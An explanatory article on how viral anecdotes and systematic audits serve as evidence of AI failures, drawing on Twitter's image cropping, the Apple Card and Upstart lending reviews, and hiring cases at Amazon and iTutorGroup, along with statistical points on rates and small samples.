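# Viral anecdotes and systematic investigation as evidence of AI misbehavior

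## What one case can show and what a measured rate can show

People learn of failures in artificial intelligence (AI) systems mainly through anecdotes and systematic investigations. An anecdote is an account of one case, true or not, told by a person involved or passed on by others. An anecdote that spreads widely in public before anyone has checked it systematically is a viral case. A systematic investigation examines many cases by a fixed method and chooses them by a stated rule, not by how much attention they drew. Anecdotes and investigations have both shaped what the public, courts and developers believe about automated lending, hiring software and chatbots, and have sometimes supported opposite conclusions.

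Arguments about viral AI failures tend to confuse four questions: whether the failure happened, how often it happens, which users it affects, and what caused it. Suppose a chatbot tells a user to stop taking a prescribed medicine. If the developer had said that the chatbot never gives such advice, one authentic transcript proves the developer wrong, whatever later tests find. But the transcript doesn't show whether the chatbot gives this advice in one conversation in a hundred or one in a hundred million. It also doesn't show whether ill users get the advice more often than healthy ones, or whether the cause was the model, a recent update, or something the user typed an hour earlier.

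### Counts and denominators

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, defines the rate of a failure as the number of observed harms (the numerator) divided by the number of occasions on which the harm could have happened (the denominator). Prevalence is the share of uses, or of users, that a problem affects. Santoro points out that reported AI harms could double in a year because systems are failing more often, people are reporting more, detection has improved, or use has doubled, and the count alone cannot show which.

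For self-driving cars the denominator is easy to get, because regulators can see miles driven as well as crashes. It is much harder to get for hiring. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many individual decisions the software affects, because employers don't have to disclose it. Even where records exist, someone has to choose the denominator. A hospital could divide the same harms by the number of outputs its AI systems produce (a single stay can trigger hundreds), the number of decisions clinicians make with an AI recommendation in view, or the number of patient visits in which an AI system was running, and get three different rates. None of these rates would show that the AI caused the harm, because that requires a comparison with care given without it.

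The numerator of a measured rate also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares language models under narrow and broad definitions of failure. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, produced gibberish in 6.10% of its outputs, while Google's Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.14%. Which model looks worse depends largely on whether gibberish counts as a failure.

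### What a clean test leaves open

Developers often answer a complaint by saying that they tested for the problem and did not find it. The strength of this evidence depends on how many tests they ran. If a system fails at a true rate *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all find no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* tests without a failure, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from zero to about 3/*n*.

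Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests and sees no failures. The failure rate may still be as high as 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If people use the system ten million times a day, that rate would mean 10,000 failures a day, so the developer's report of no failures and a user's screenshot of one could both be accurate. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 3,000 tests are too few to show that. Lowering the upper limit to 1 in a million would take three million tests without a failure.

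Drug safety has faced this problem for decades. Regulators expect companies to use the rule when a side effect never appeared in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and their guidance advises against estimating a frequency from the reports that patients and doctors happen to send in. As a result, a drug's label can make a very rare side effect look more common than it is. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* evaluates any finding of "zero events" by how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, and by how many patients the researchers followed and for how long. Thorough detection matters at least as much for AI, because the rule assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the tester would recognize a failure.

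A language model can also answer the same prompt differently each time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) put each prompt to each model three times, and 81.7% of the prompt–model pairs showed no failure. But three answers without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% on that prompt, using the exact formula because the sample is too small for 3/*n*.

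Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. They estimate each test query's probability of producing a bad answer, even when none has appeared, and then extrapolate from the riskiest queries. When they forecast from 900 samples to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is useful, but a factor of ten is a wide margin, and the method still needs test queries that resemble the real ones.

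### What a striking post is worth

A true post about an AI system can still be weak evidence about that system. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given evidence, multiplies the prior odds on a hypothesis by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The post is weak evidence for the hypothesis if this ratio is close to 1.

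Suppose, with invented numbers, that a loan-screening tool handles one million applicants a month. Even an unbiased tool will make some decisions that look outrageous, say one in 100,000, or ten a month. If a biased tool makes fifty, and one in five affected applicants posts about the decision, the unbiased tool will lead to an average of two posts a month and the biased tool to ten. The chance of at least one post in a month is about 86% for the unbiased tool and above 99.9% for the biased one. An observer who initially thought bias 10% likely should raise that estimate to about 11% after learning that such a post exists.

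Suppose instead that the observer picks one applicant at random and finds the same outrageous decision. A biased tool makes that discovery five times as likely, so the observer's belief that the tool is biased should rise from 10% to about 36%. Only the way the story reached the observer has changed. Statisticians call the distortion in the first version a selection effect, meaning that the cases people see differ from those they do not.

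Ten posts in a month would be overwhelming evidence of bias if an unbiased tool would produce only two. But if a news story prompted every aggrieved applicant to post, an unbiased tool might also produce ten, and the count alone would not show bias. Drug-safety investigators face the same difficulty. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* describes how they calculate the probability of seeing the observed number of cases by chance, given how common the illness is anyway and how many patients took the drug. Because many cases go unreported, they may repeat the calculation with the number of cases multiplied by up to ten. For most AI systems, nobody has published the background rate of the problem, the number of people exposed, or the share who report it. Pooled reporting is an attempt to work around these gaps.

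### Which failures spread

Most posts about AI get little attention. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the failures that do spread tend to affect many kinds of user, to be funny or inflammatory, and to be easy to show in a screenshot. A flaw that harms a small group in a way that does not fit into a popular post may never come to public attention.

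Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, studied posts that spread widely. They use the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for the ways ordinary users detect, investigate and make sense of harmful behavior in the software they use day to day. Typically someone notices a problem and tells others, a crowd proposes and tests explanations, and sometimes the company changes something. The researchers started with high-profile cases they already knew and then searched news and social media, so their 15 cases are a sample of stories that spread. In nine of the 15, the person who first raised the problem was a researcher, programmer, engineer or technology entrepreneur (the entrepreneur complained that his Apple Card limit was 20 times his wife's), though people without that kind of standing presumably run into failures too.

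The amount of publicity a complaint gets is a poor guide to whether it is right. From 2011 on, small-business owners suspected that the review site Yelp was hiding good reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising. They compared notes on Yelp's own forums, filed lawsuits and drew a great deal of publicity, but the lawsuits failed and nobody proved the bias. At Booking.com, hotel guests who gave the lowest mark in every category found that the site turned this into a score of 2.5 out of 10. A researcher later confirmed this bias with a formal audit, but hardly anyone heard about it. Shen and colleagues suggest that the Yelp complaints may have drawn more attention because the owners' livelihoods were at stake and because they had somewhere to talk to one another, which the hotel guests did not.

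Users also find things that formal testing misses. Shen and colleagues describe a product team that spent many months removing racial and gender bias from image-captioning software. After release, the team learned that the software was labeling mosques and synagogues as churches, an error no one on the team had thought to look for. Tests measure the failures their designers had in mind, and a user's anecdote can identify another one to test for.

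### Twitter's image cropping, from post to measurement

The case of Twitter's photo cropping began with a single post and ended with a measured rate. Starting in 2018, Twitter cropped photo previews using a saliency model, software trained on eye-tracking data to predict where people will look first. Each crop centered on the point that scored highest.

In September 2020 Colin Madland, a white PhD student, posted a screenshot of a video call to show that Zoom was failing to recognize his Black colleague's face. According to The Irish Times' *Twitter apologises for its ‘racist’ image cropping algorithm*, Twitter's preview then showed only Madland. He flipped the image and got the same result. Höppner (2020) reported in *Is Twitter's image-cropping feature racist?* that the programmer Tony Arcieri uploaded tall collages of Barack Obama and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell with the faces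 in different positions. The preview showed McConnell each time. Someone suggested that the software might be responding to McConnell's red tie, but swapping the two men's ties made no difference. *Twitter apparently fixed their picture cropping*, by Hug, Hunziker and Scheuner, recounts that users who repeated the test always saw McConnell, and that many concluded the software was racially biased.

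Contrary evidence appeared within days. PetaPixel's *Twitter's Photo Cropping Algorithm Draws Heat for Possible Racial Bias* (2020) noted that a photograph of Obama with a brighter, higher-contrast smile reversed the result every time. Gizmodo Australia reported a controlled test in which the data scientist Vinay Prabhu used standardized portraits and found that the crop favored the Black face in 52 of 92 images. The margin of error for 92 images is about ten percentage points either way, so his result was compatible with no preference.

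The many repetitions of the Obama–McConnell test were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because the software always picks the highest-scoring point and so tends to pick the same winner from the same two photographs. A thousand reposts of one pair provide a lot of evidence about that pair, but little more than a single trial would about Black and white faces in general.

Twitter replied that it had tested the software before launch. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) describes 200 trials for each pair of groups, which showed no sign of racial or gender bias. The margin of error on 200 trials is about seven percentage points either way, so the test could easily have missed a modest bias.

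The company's second attempt was far larger. In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), all Twitter employees, collected celebrity portraits from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia: 621 of Black women, 1,348 of Black men, 213 of white women and 606 of white men. For each of the six possible pairings of these groups, they drew one portrait at random from each group, joined the two side by side, ran the software and noted which portrait contained the highest-scoring point. They did this 10,000 times per pairing, which reduced the margin of error to one percentage point for this collection of portraits. Software that favored neither group would pick each one half the time.

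Twitter's image-cropping software picked white people over Black people 54% of the time, according to the figures in *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021). The viral posts were right about the direction of the bias but greatly overstated its size, if "always McConnell, never Obama" was meant to describe the software. A single crop is also weak evidence of a bias this small. Given a random pair of Black and white portraits, Twitter's software picks the white face with probability 0.54, compared with 0.50 for unbiased software, a likelihood ratio of 1.08. Users had also pointed to crops that chose men over women, but the software chose women 58% of the time, so the posts were wrong about the direction of the gender bias.

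Prabhu followed up with Whaley and Birhane in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*. They rebuilt the exact format of the viral image, a very tall strip with a face at each end and white space between, and filled it with standardized portraits, making 500 strips per pairing. The lean was much stronger in that format.

| The preview favored | Yee and colleagues: celebrity portraits side by side | Prabhu and colleagues: format of the viral image |
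|---|---|---|
| White person over Black person | 54% | 70% |
| White woman over Black woman | 57% | 82% |
| White man over Black man | 52% | 59% |
| White woman over Black man | 63.5% | 90% |
| Woman over man | 58% | 66% |

The pairing that caused the scandal, a white man against a Black man, shows the smallest imbalance in both columns. Black women fared much worse against white women than Black men did against white men, but hardly any of the famous posts were about Black women.

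Tests of a second complaint, that the software cropped to women's bodies instead of their faces, show even more clearly that a rate depends on the choice of pictures. Yee and colleagues checked 100 photographs of each gender and found that at most three per hundred were cropped away from the head, usually to something like the number on a sports jersey. Prabhu and colleagues took 336 red-carpet photographs of women in front of logo-covered backdrops, the sort of picture users had complained about, and found body-centered crops in 138 of them, or 41%. Both results can be correct, but neither gives the prevalence on Twitter, because neither team drew its pictures at random from what people were posting.

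The cause also remained unsettled. When Yee and colleagues scored each portrait separately instead of in joined pairs, the preference for white men over Black men reversed and the preference for white women faded. They suspected that lighter skin stood out against the dark backgrounds of most of the portraits, but called this explanation speculative. Prabhu and colleagues found that changing an image's lighting, background or proportions could transform the results, and warned that this made it easy to produce whatever figure one wanted.

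Twitter promised to rely less on automatic cropping in October 2020, months before it had any of these numbers, and in May 2021 it began showing standard-sized photographs uncropped to all users. Yee and colleagues argued that even a perfect 50–50 split would not have justified the software, because it could not account for what a picture meant to the person posting it and did not let that person choose the crop.

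## Credit: the Apple Card complaint and reviews of lenders' full records

People could check the posts about Twitter's cropping by uploading two photographs themselves, but they can't check a credit decision this way, because the lender holds the applications, credit scores and outcomes, and each applicant sees only one result. Public complaints about biased lending therefore tend to stay unresolved until someone gets access to the lender's full records. A New York regulator got that access for the Apple Card after a viral complaint, and a law firm got it for the online lending platform Upstart after criticism from advocacy groups. The two reviews compared applicants in different ways, which partly explains why their findings differed.

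US regulators and courts have recognized two forms of discrimination in lending. Disparate treatment is deliberately treating people differently because of a protected trait such as sex or race, for example by giving women lower credit limits because they are women. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking rule produces worse outcomes for a protected group without adequate justification. For example, a bank might require ten years of credit history in the applicant's own name. If fewer women than men have that much history, and the requirement does little to predict who will repay, the rule has a disparate impact on women even if nobody at the bank intended it.

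### The Apple Card complaint and investigation

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019. Apple advertised the card as its own creation, but Goldman decided who got one and on what terms. On November 7, 2019, a technology entrepreneur began posting on Twitter that Goldman had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a community property state, where spouses jointly own most of what either acquires during the marriage. He blamed sex discrimination and complained that a customer service agent could not explain the algorithm behind the decision. A co-founder of Apple replied that Goldman had offered him much better terms than his wife, although they shared accounts and held their assets jointly. Within days Goldman had reviewed both couples' files again and raised the women's limits to match their husbands'.

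The complaints were persuasive because each couple looked like a paired test, an experiment that submits two cases that differ in only one trait and compares the results. Husband and wife had the same household income and assets, so sex seemed to be the only difference. But the replies could not show how often wives did worse than husbands, because couples in which the wife got the higher limit had little reason to post.

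New York's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, opened an investigation, which it describes in its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). Its staff read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and met with Apple and Goldman. They also obtained Goldman's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants from the card's launch to the first complaints. Because the data stopped there, Goldman could not have improved the figures by changing its decisions after the bad publicity.

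The department's analysts used regression to estimate how outcomes differed between women and men while holding other characteristics constant. They concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The department found no policy of giving women lower limits and no sign that Goldman had judged women by a different standard. It reported no evidence of disparate treatment or unlawful disparate impact.

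The department also asked Goldman to explain its decision about each person who had complained to the department of discrimination. Every time, Goldman could point to factors such as the applicant's credit score, income, debts or missed payments, and the decisions appeared to follow its written policy. Spouses who shared their finances typically had different credit scores. Sometimes only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and a line of credit while the other had a single card. The Apple Card's design made these differences more visible. Many couples share a card by making one spouse an "authorized user" of the other's account, which involves no credit check. The Apple Card did not allow this, so both spouses had to apply, and Goldman evaluated them separately.

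The department did criticize the companies. Federal law requires a lender to explain why it refused credit but not why it set a low limit, so many customers got no reason for a result that surprised them. Goldman also made new cardholders wait six months before they could appeal. It dropped this rule within days of the tweets, which the department took as evidence that Goldman could have handled appeals sooner. The department partly blamed internal deadlines and pressure to launch by a particular date. During the investigation, Apple and Goldman launched a program that gives some declined applicants step-by-step instructions for qualifying later. By March 2021, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had won approval.

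### What the regression leaves open

With nearly 400,000 applicants, random error is a minor concern. If half were women, the margin of error on the difference between men's and women's approval rates would be at most about 0.3 percentage points. It is harder to know what the analysts compared, because the department did not publish the regression's specification or coefficients. Outsiders cannot tell whether the analysts tested approvals, credit limits, interest rates or all three, which characteristics they held constant, or how large a gap they would have treated as a violation. They also cannot tell how the analysts determined each applicant's sex.

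The choice of characteristics to hold constant can decide the result. The table below uses invented numbers for a bank that considers only whether an applicant's credit file is long or short.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Long file: approved | 540 of 600 (90%) | 270 of 300 (90%) |
| Short file: approved | 160 of 400 (40%) | 280 of 700 (40%) |
| All applicants: approved | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 550 of 1,000 (55%) |

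The raw gap between all men and all women is 15 percentage points, but the adjusted gap between men and women with the same kind of file is zero. An analyst who held file length constant could truthfully report that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had the same outcomes, and a woman who complained that the bank turned women down more often would also be right.

Whether the bank has done anything wrong depends on why short files are a disadvantage. If people with short files default more often, and this is equally true of women and men, the bank has a reason for its rule. But suppose many of the women have short files because they spent years paying the household's bills on cards in their husbands' names, and they repay as reliably as people with long files. The bank is then turning away good customers, most of them women, and a regression that holds file length constant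 will still show no gap. One way to find the problem is to check whether approved women with short files default less often than the bank predicted. The department's report describes no such check. The check also can't cover the people the bank rejected, because nobody learns whether they would have repaid.

Raw approval rates can also mislead. If the women who applied for a card had better credit than the men, equal approval rates could hide worse treatment of women. Comparing similar applicants is therefore a sensible way to look for disparate treatment. It is an incomplete way to look for disparate impact, because the characteristics used to decide who counts as similar may cause the disparity.

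### How strong are the two sides?

The complainants have a better case than the department's conclusion suggests. A 20-fold difference between two people who share a household's money is very large, and the department never published the reason for it. Its statement that spouses typically had different credit profiles does not by itself justify a difference of that size. If Goldman heavily weighted credit in the applicant's own name, it would have penalized people whose spouses held the family's accounts, and a regression that controlled for those accounts would have missed this. The complainants were also right that nobody had given them an explanation and that the appeals rule was unreasonable.

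Goldman's decision to raise the two wives' limits is not strong evidence that the original decisions were biased. A bank facing a scandal involving a co-founder of its business partner would have good reason to raise the limits either way.

The department's case rests on evidence the couples had not seen. Spouses know their joint income and assets, but they may never have compared their credit files, and the department's reviews found real differences between those files. The department also had relevant experience, since its examiners regularly test state-chartered banks for discrimination and in the preceding year had found improper practices at other lenders, including too much staff discretion in evaluating applications. If Goldman had used sex directly or applied a harsher standard to women, a regression on this many applicants should have shown it.

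The evidence makes disparate treatment unlikely. Disparate impact is less settled, because the department did not publish a raw gap or describe a search for a fairer way to judge the same applicants. Goldman had tried one alternative for some applicants with little or no credit history. It looked at their past purchases of Apple devices and the payment methods they had on file with Apple, and capped the limits of those it approved at $2,500. It ended the program after concluding that the data did not make its decisions more accurate.

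The people who complained were also unusual. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services, they generally had good access to credit elsewhere, and almost all of them complained because past experience had led them to expect better from Apple and Goldman. People who expect a refusal are less likely to report one. The department stressed that its findings did not show that access to credit was equal. It gave payday loans as one example of how credit scores can mislead. Payday lenders usually don't tell credit bureaus when a borrower repays, though unpaid loans often end up on credit reports, so borrowers can damage their scores by defaulting but usually cannot improve them by paying on time. The department also noted that people with limited access to mainstream banks tend to live in communities of color. Few of them are likely to have appeared in a thread about surprising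 Apple Card limits.

### The billing failures that the thread did not raise

In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, penalized both companies over a different problem. Customers who dispute a credit card charge have a legal right to an investigation. Apple Card customers reported disputes through screens that Apple had built, and Apple was supposed to forward the reports to Goldman. ABC News' *Apple and Goldman Sachs must pay $89 million* recounts that Apple failed to forward tens of thousands of them. Goldman mishandled many of the disputes it did receive. CFPB's *Goldman Sachs Bank USA* lists missed deadlines, inadequate investigations, and negative reports to credit bureaus about charges that were still under dispute. Some customers told Goldman they had not authorized a charge, and Goldman held them responsible for it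 before reasonably investigating their claims.

The bureau also found that both companies had misled customers about interest-free installment plans for Apple devices. It ordered Goldman to pay $19.8 million to customers plus a $45 million penalty, and Apple to pay a $25 million penalty. The failures affected hundreds of thousands of cardholders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Goldman, Apple to Pay $89 Million After CFPB Card Probe* (2024). The bureau ended its order against Apple early, in September 2025, after the company had paid, according to the CFPB's *Apple Inc*.

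On August 16, 2019, Goldman's board received a warning that the system for handling disputed charges was "not fully ready," and Apple and Goldman launched the card four days later. That was almost three months before the tweets about credit limits, but the viral thread did not mention the problem. A lost dispute makes a less striking post than a 20-fold gap between a husband's and wife's credit limits, and a customer whose dispute was lost could not know that thousands of others had been lost too. The New York investigation did not report the problem either, although it examined the card and criticized its rushed launch. Its analysts had set out to study lending decisions, and even a full set of application records does not show what happens when a cardholder later disputes a charge.

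### Upstart and the unadjusted gap

Upstart's platform uses machine learning to decide whether borrowers qualify for loans from its partner banks and at what price. Besides the usual financial data, it considers applicants' education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, concluded in a study that applicants who had attended historically Black colleges or Hispanic-serving institutions paid more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed the findings. In December 2020, after several senators had written to the company, Upstart agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model under an agreement with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization.

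The monitor had much better access than the advocates, but it did not test the model they had criticized. Before the monitoring began, Upstart had switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores to grouping them by their graduates' average income. It also adjusted these incomes so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial minority group were equal, on average, to other colleges. The monitor took no position on the original study, and its results cannot show whether that study was right.

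Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) measures disparities in approvals with the adverse impact ratio, the approval rate of the protected group divided by that of a comparison group. In the invented table above, the ratio for women is 55% divided by 70%, or 0.79. For interest rates, the firm used the standardized mean difference, the gap between the two groups' average rates divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely rates vary among all applicants. Relman Colfax looked further only if a gap was both statistically significant, meaning unlikely to be due to chance, and large enough to matter in practice. It counted a gap as large enough if the adverse impact ratio was below 0.90 or the standardized mean difference was above 0.30.

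These comparisons did not adjust for creditworthiness. Relman Colfax reasoned that even a legitimate measure of creditworthiness might have a less discriminatory substitute, and that an analyst who adjusts for the measure at the outset will never look for one. The firm therefore treated the raw gap as a reason to investigate, not as proof of discrimination, and noted that credit models often show a gap of this size for at least one group.

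Relman Colfax found that the ratio of Black applicants' approval rate to white applicants' was below the 0.90 threshold in data from early 2021, the third quarter of 2021, and early 2022. Women were approved less often than men, but their ratio stayed above the threshold. Hispanic applicants were approved more often than white applicants in the first data set and less often in the last, but their ratio also stayed above the threshold. The analysis of the two 2021 data sets included only people who met at least one partner bank's basic requirements, so the gaps came mostly from Upstart's model rather than the banks' own rules.

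Black, Hispanic and female applicants also faced somewhat higher interest rates, but none of these differences exceeded the threshold of 0.30 standard deviations. A difference below that threshold isn't necessarily trivial. With a hypothetical standard deviation of six percentage points, a group could pay an average of 1.8 points more, or $180 a year on a balance of $10,000, without exceeding it.

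The monitor also looked for close proxies, meaning variables that help a model predict repayment solely or largely because they reveal a protected trait. Using a close proxy for race is legally much like using race itself. Relman Colfax found no evidence that any single variable was a close proxy for race, national origin or sex. Some variables were good at predicting whether an applicant was 62 or older, but that did not seem to be the main reason they helped predict repayment. The test had a significant limitation because the firm could examine variables only one at a time, and a machine-learning model can combine several harmless-looking variables into a proxy.

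The monitor found a large approval gap but no proxy that would explain it. A model can produce such a gap through ordinary financial variables, such as income or debt, that predict repayment but are unequally distributed across groups. The result also shows how much the New York finding depended on the method. If the state's analysts had applied the monitor's test to the Apple Card, they might have found a raw gap between women and men that needed further study. Upstart's gap for Black applicants might have shrunk or disappeared if the monitor had compared only applicants with equivalent credit characteristics.

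### The deadlock over a less discriminatory model

In a full disparate-impact analysis, the analyst asks first whether a model disproportionately harms a protected group, then whether it serves a legitimate business need, and finally whether a less discriminatory model could meet the same need. Upstart's monitor assumed that predicting repayment was a legitimate need and concentrated on the search for an alternative. By varying the model's settings and combination of variables, it found a version that reduced the disparity for Black applicants and would probably have been workable. Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete, so the monitor recommended that Upstart repeat the search with each new version.

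The company and the monitor then disagreed about how accurate an alternative would have to be. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Upstart's current model scores 80.0 on the company's measure of accuracy, but could easily score between 79 and 81 on a new batch of borrowers. A less discriminatory model scores 79.4. The monitor would accept it because 79.4 is within the current model's normal range. Upstart wanted to compare the two models directly on the same borrowers, which cancels out much of the random variation. It might then find that the alternative scores 0.6 lower, give or take 0.2, which would indicate that the alternative is slightly less accurate.

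Upstart argued that its business depends on precision. It relies on money from banks and investors, who are highly sensitive to errors in predicted losses, so it might lose funding over a drop in precision that a traditional bank could tolerate. The monitor, Relman Colfax, replied in its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), that a difference can be statistically detectable and still too small to matter. The current model was built to do well on this measure of precision, so a fairer alternative will often score a little lower. If a company rejects alternatives for any shortfall, it can search for them before every update and rarely adopt one.

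The monitor has the better argument on this last point, because a large enough sample can make even a negligible difference statistically significant. But its evidence on the drawbacks of switching models was mixed. The alternative predicted default alone essentially as well as the current model, but Upstart also needs to predict early repayment, and the monitor expected the change to affect Upstart's lenders and investors. The monitor acknowledged that a court could side with either party. No court has decided the question for Upstart, and the monitoring ended in March 2024 with the two sides still at an impasse.

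Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold for starting a search. It also developed a newer technique for reducing disparities, but planned to use it on approval gaps mainly when the ratio fell below 0.80, citing operating costs. Relman Colfax recommended using it below 0.90.

### A state settlement over untested models

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with a student loan company in a case that raised a concern similar to the one about Upstart. The National Law Review reports that the company's models considered the default rate among each college's borrowers, so an applicant could be scored lower because other people from the same college had defaulted. The state alleged that this produced worse outcomes for certain racial groups and that the company had never tested its models for disparate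 impact.

The state also alleged that the company's denial notices did not give the real reasons for its decisions. An applicant rejected partly because of a college's default rate could not have known this, and so could not have complained about it accurately. The state further alleged that staff could override the models without written rules, which led to inconsistent results for similar applicants. The case ended in a settlement, so no court has tested these allegations. The settlement requires annual fair-lending tests, the removal of certain variables, and reports to the attorney general.

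### Federal policy on disparate impact

The federal government has since stopped using disparate impact to enforce the main law on credit discrimination, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. The act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits and doesn't mention effects, but in 1977 the Federal Reserve, which then wrote the rules under the act, adopted an "effects test." It relied on congressional reports, including a Senate report saying that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives.

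The CFPB, which took over these rules in 2011, reversed that interpretation in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). It argued that the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under other civil rights laws because those laws contain specific language about effects, which the credit act lacks. A 2025 executive order had told agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The bureau received about 64,500 comments on its proposal and finalized it unchanged, effective July 21, 2026. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau had already stopped looking for disparate impact by that spring and was focusing on direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

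Disparate treatment remains illegal, but a raw gap like the one at Upstart no longer leads the federal bureau to ask whether the lender could use a fairer model. An applicant's complaint can't easily replace that inquiry, because disparate impact is visible only across many decisions, and rejected applicants seldom see direct evidence of intent.

The rule may not last. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn it in federal court in Massachusetts (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit act covers disparate impact, so judges could disagree with the bureau.

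Mortgages also fall under the Fair Housing Act, and in 2015 the Supreme Court held that this law does allow disparate-impact claims. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to withdraw its rules for judging these claims. Lehman (2026) explains in *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that the change would leave courts to decide such cases without the department's guidance.

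Some states are moving in the opposite direction. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would continue to enforce existing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey's own disparate-impact rules took effect in late 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block them (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). If the rules remain in force, a lender in New Jersey could have to justify a disparity that the federal bureau no longer looks for.

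## Hiring complaints and leaks, and how far courts have tested them

Rejected job applicants, like rejected borrowers, see their own result but not the records behind it. The best-known complaints about hiring software have not led to published reviews like those of the Apple Card and Upstart. They come from a leak at Amazon, an applicant who changed her birth date on a form, and a lawsuit against the software company Workday. The applicant's evidence was only two applications, but it was the easiest of the three to interpret. More than 15,000 people have joined the Workday suit, and after almost four years no court has decided whether the software is biased.

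### Amazon's abandoned résumé tool

In October 2018 Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported that Amazon had built and then abandoned software that rated job applicants. His story, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, relied on five unnamed people familiar with the project. They told him a team had been working since 2014 on software that gave each résumé one to five stars. The team trained it on résumés Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realized that the software was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's," as in "women's chess club captain," and résumés from graduates of two women's colleges.

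Amazon changed the software to treat those terms neutrally, but could not be sure that the software wouldn't sort candidates by sex in other ways. The software also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. The company disbanded the team by early 2017.

Amazon replied that its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Dastin's sources said that recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but had not relied solely on them, and Amazon did not dispute that. The two accounts conflict only if looking at a recommendation counts as evaluating a candidate.

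Five insiders described the project and Amazon did not deny the fault, so the fault was probably real. Its size is unknown because Amazon never published the software, the training data or its own test results, and no outsider has published a test of the tool. The word "women's" may have lowered an applicant's rating by a tenth of a star or by three stars, and it is unclear whether it kept anyone from being hired.

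The usual explanation, that the software learned its bias from mostly male résumés, is also incomplete. Suppose 900 of 1,000 past applicants were men, and Amazon had hired 10% of both the men and the women. Software that predicts who gets hired would have no basis for marking down the word "women's," because applicants who used it did as well as everyone else. But software that favors résumés similar to those of the 100 people hired, 90 of them men, might mark the word down as unusual. A penalty could also arise if Amazon had hired women at a lower rate than men. Dastin did not report what the team had trained the software to predict, so outsiders can't tell which of these happened.

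### The iTutorGroup applicant who changed her birth date

iTutorGroup recruited tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. Its application form asked for a date of birth. In March 2020 a woman over 55 entered her real birth date and immediately received a rejection. The next day she submitted the same application with a more recent birth date, and the company offered her an interview.

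She had run a small paired test. Her two applications differed only in the birth date and the day she sent them, whereas the husbands and wives who compared Apple Card limits turned out to have different credit files. To illustrate with invented numbers, a company with an age cutoff might produce this pair of results 90% of the time, while a company without one might reverse itself overnight 2% of the time, perhaps because a new position had opened. The likelihood ratio would then be 45, which would raise an observer's belief in an age cutoff from 10% to 83%.

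One pair can be this informative because a cutoff produces the same result every time. Suppose the software only lowered older applicants' chance of an interview from 10% to 8%. The older version would be rejected and the younger one would get an interview 9.2% of the time, compared with 9.0% if the software ignored age, so a single pair would be nearly worthless as evidence.

Her test also couldn't show where the cutoff lay or how many people it affected. In May 2022, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, sued iTutorGroup. It alleged that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and that it had turned away more than 200 qualified US applicants because of their age. The applicant could not have discovered the separate limit for men from her own two forms.

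In 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to rejected applicants and to adopt new anti-discrimination policies. It denied wrongdoing, and because it settled, no court ruled on the allegations. The alleged rule was a fixed age limit, which requires no machine learning, although news coverage often presented the case as the commission's first settlement over AI discrimination.

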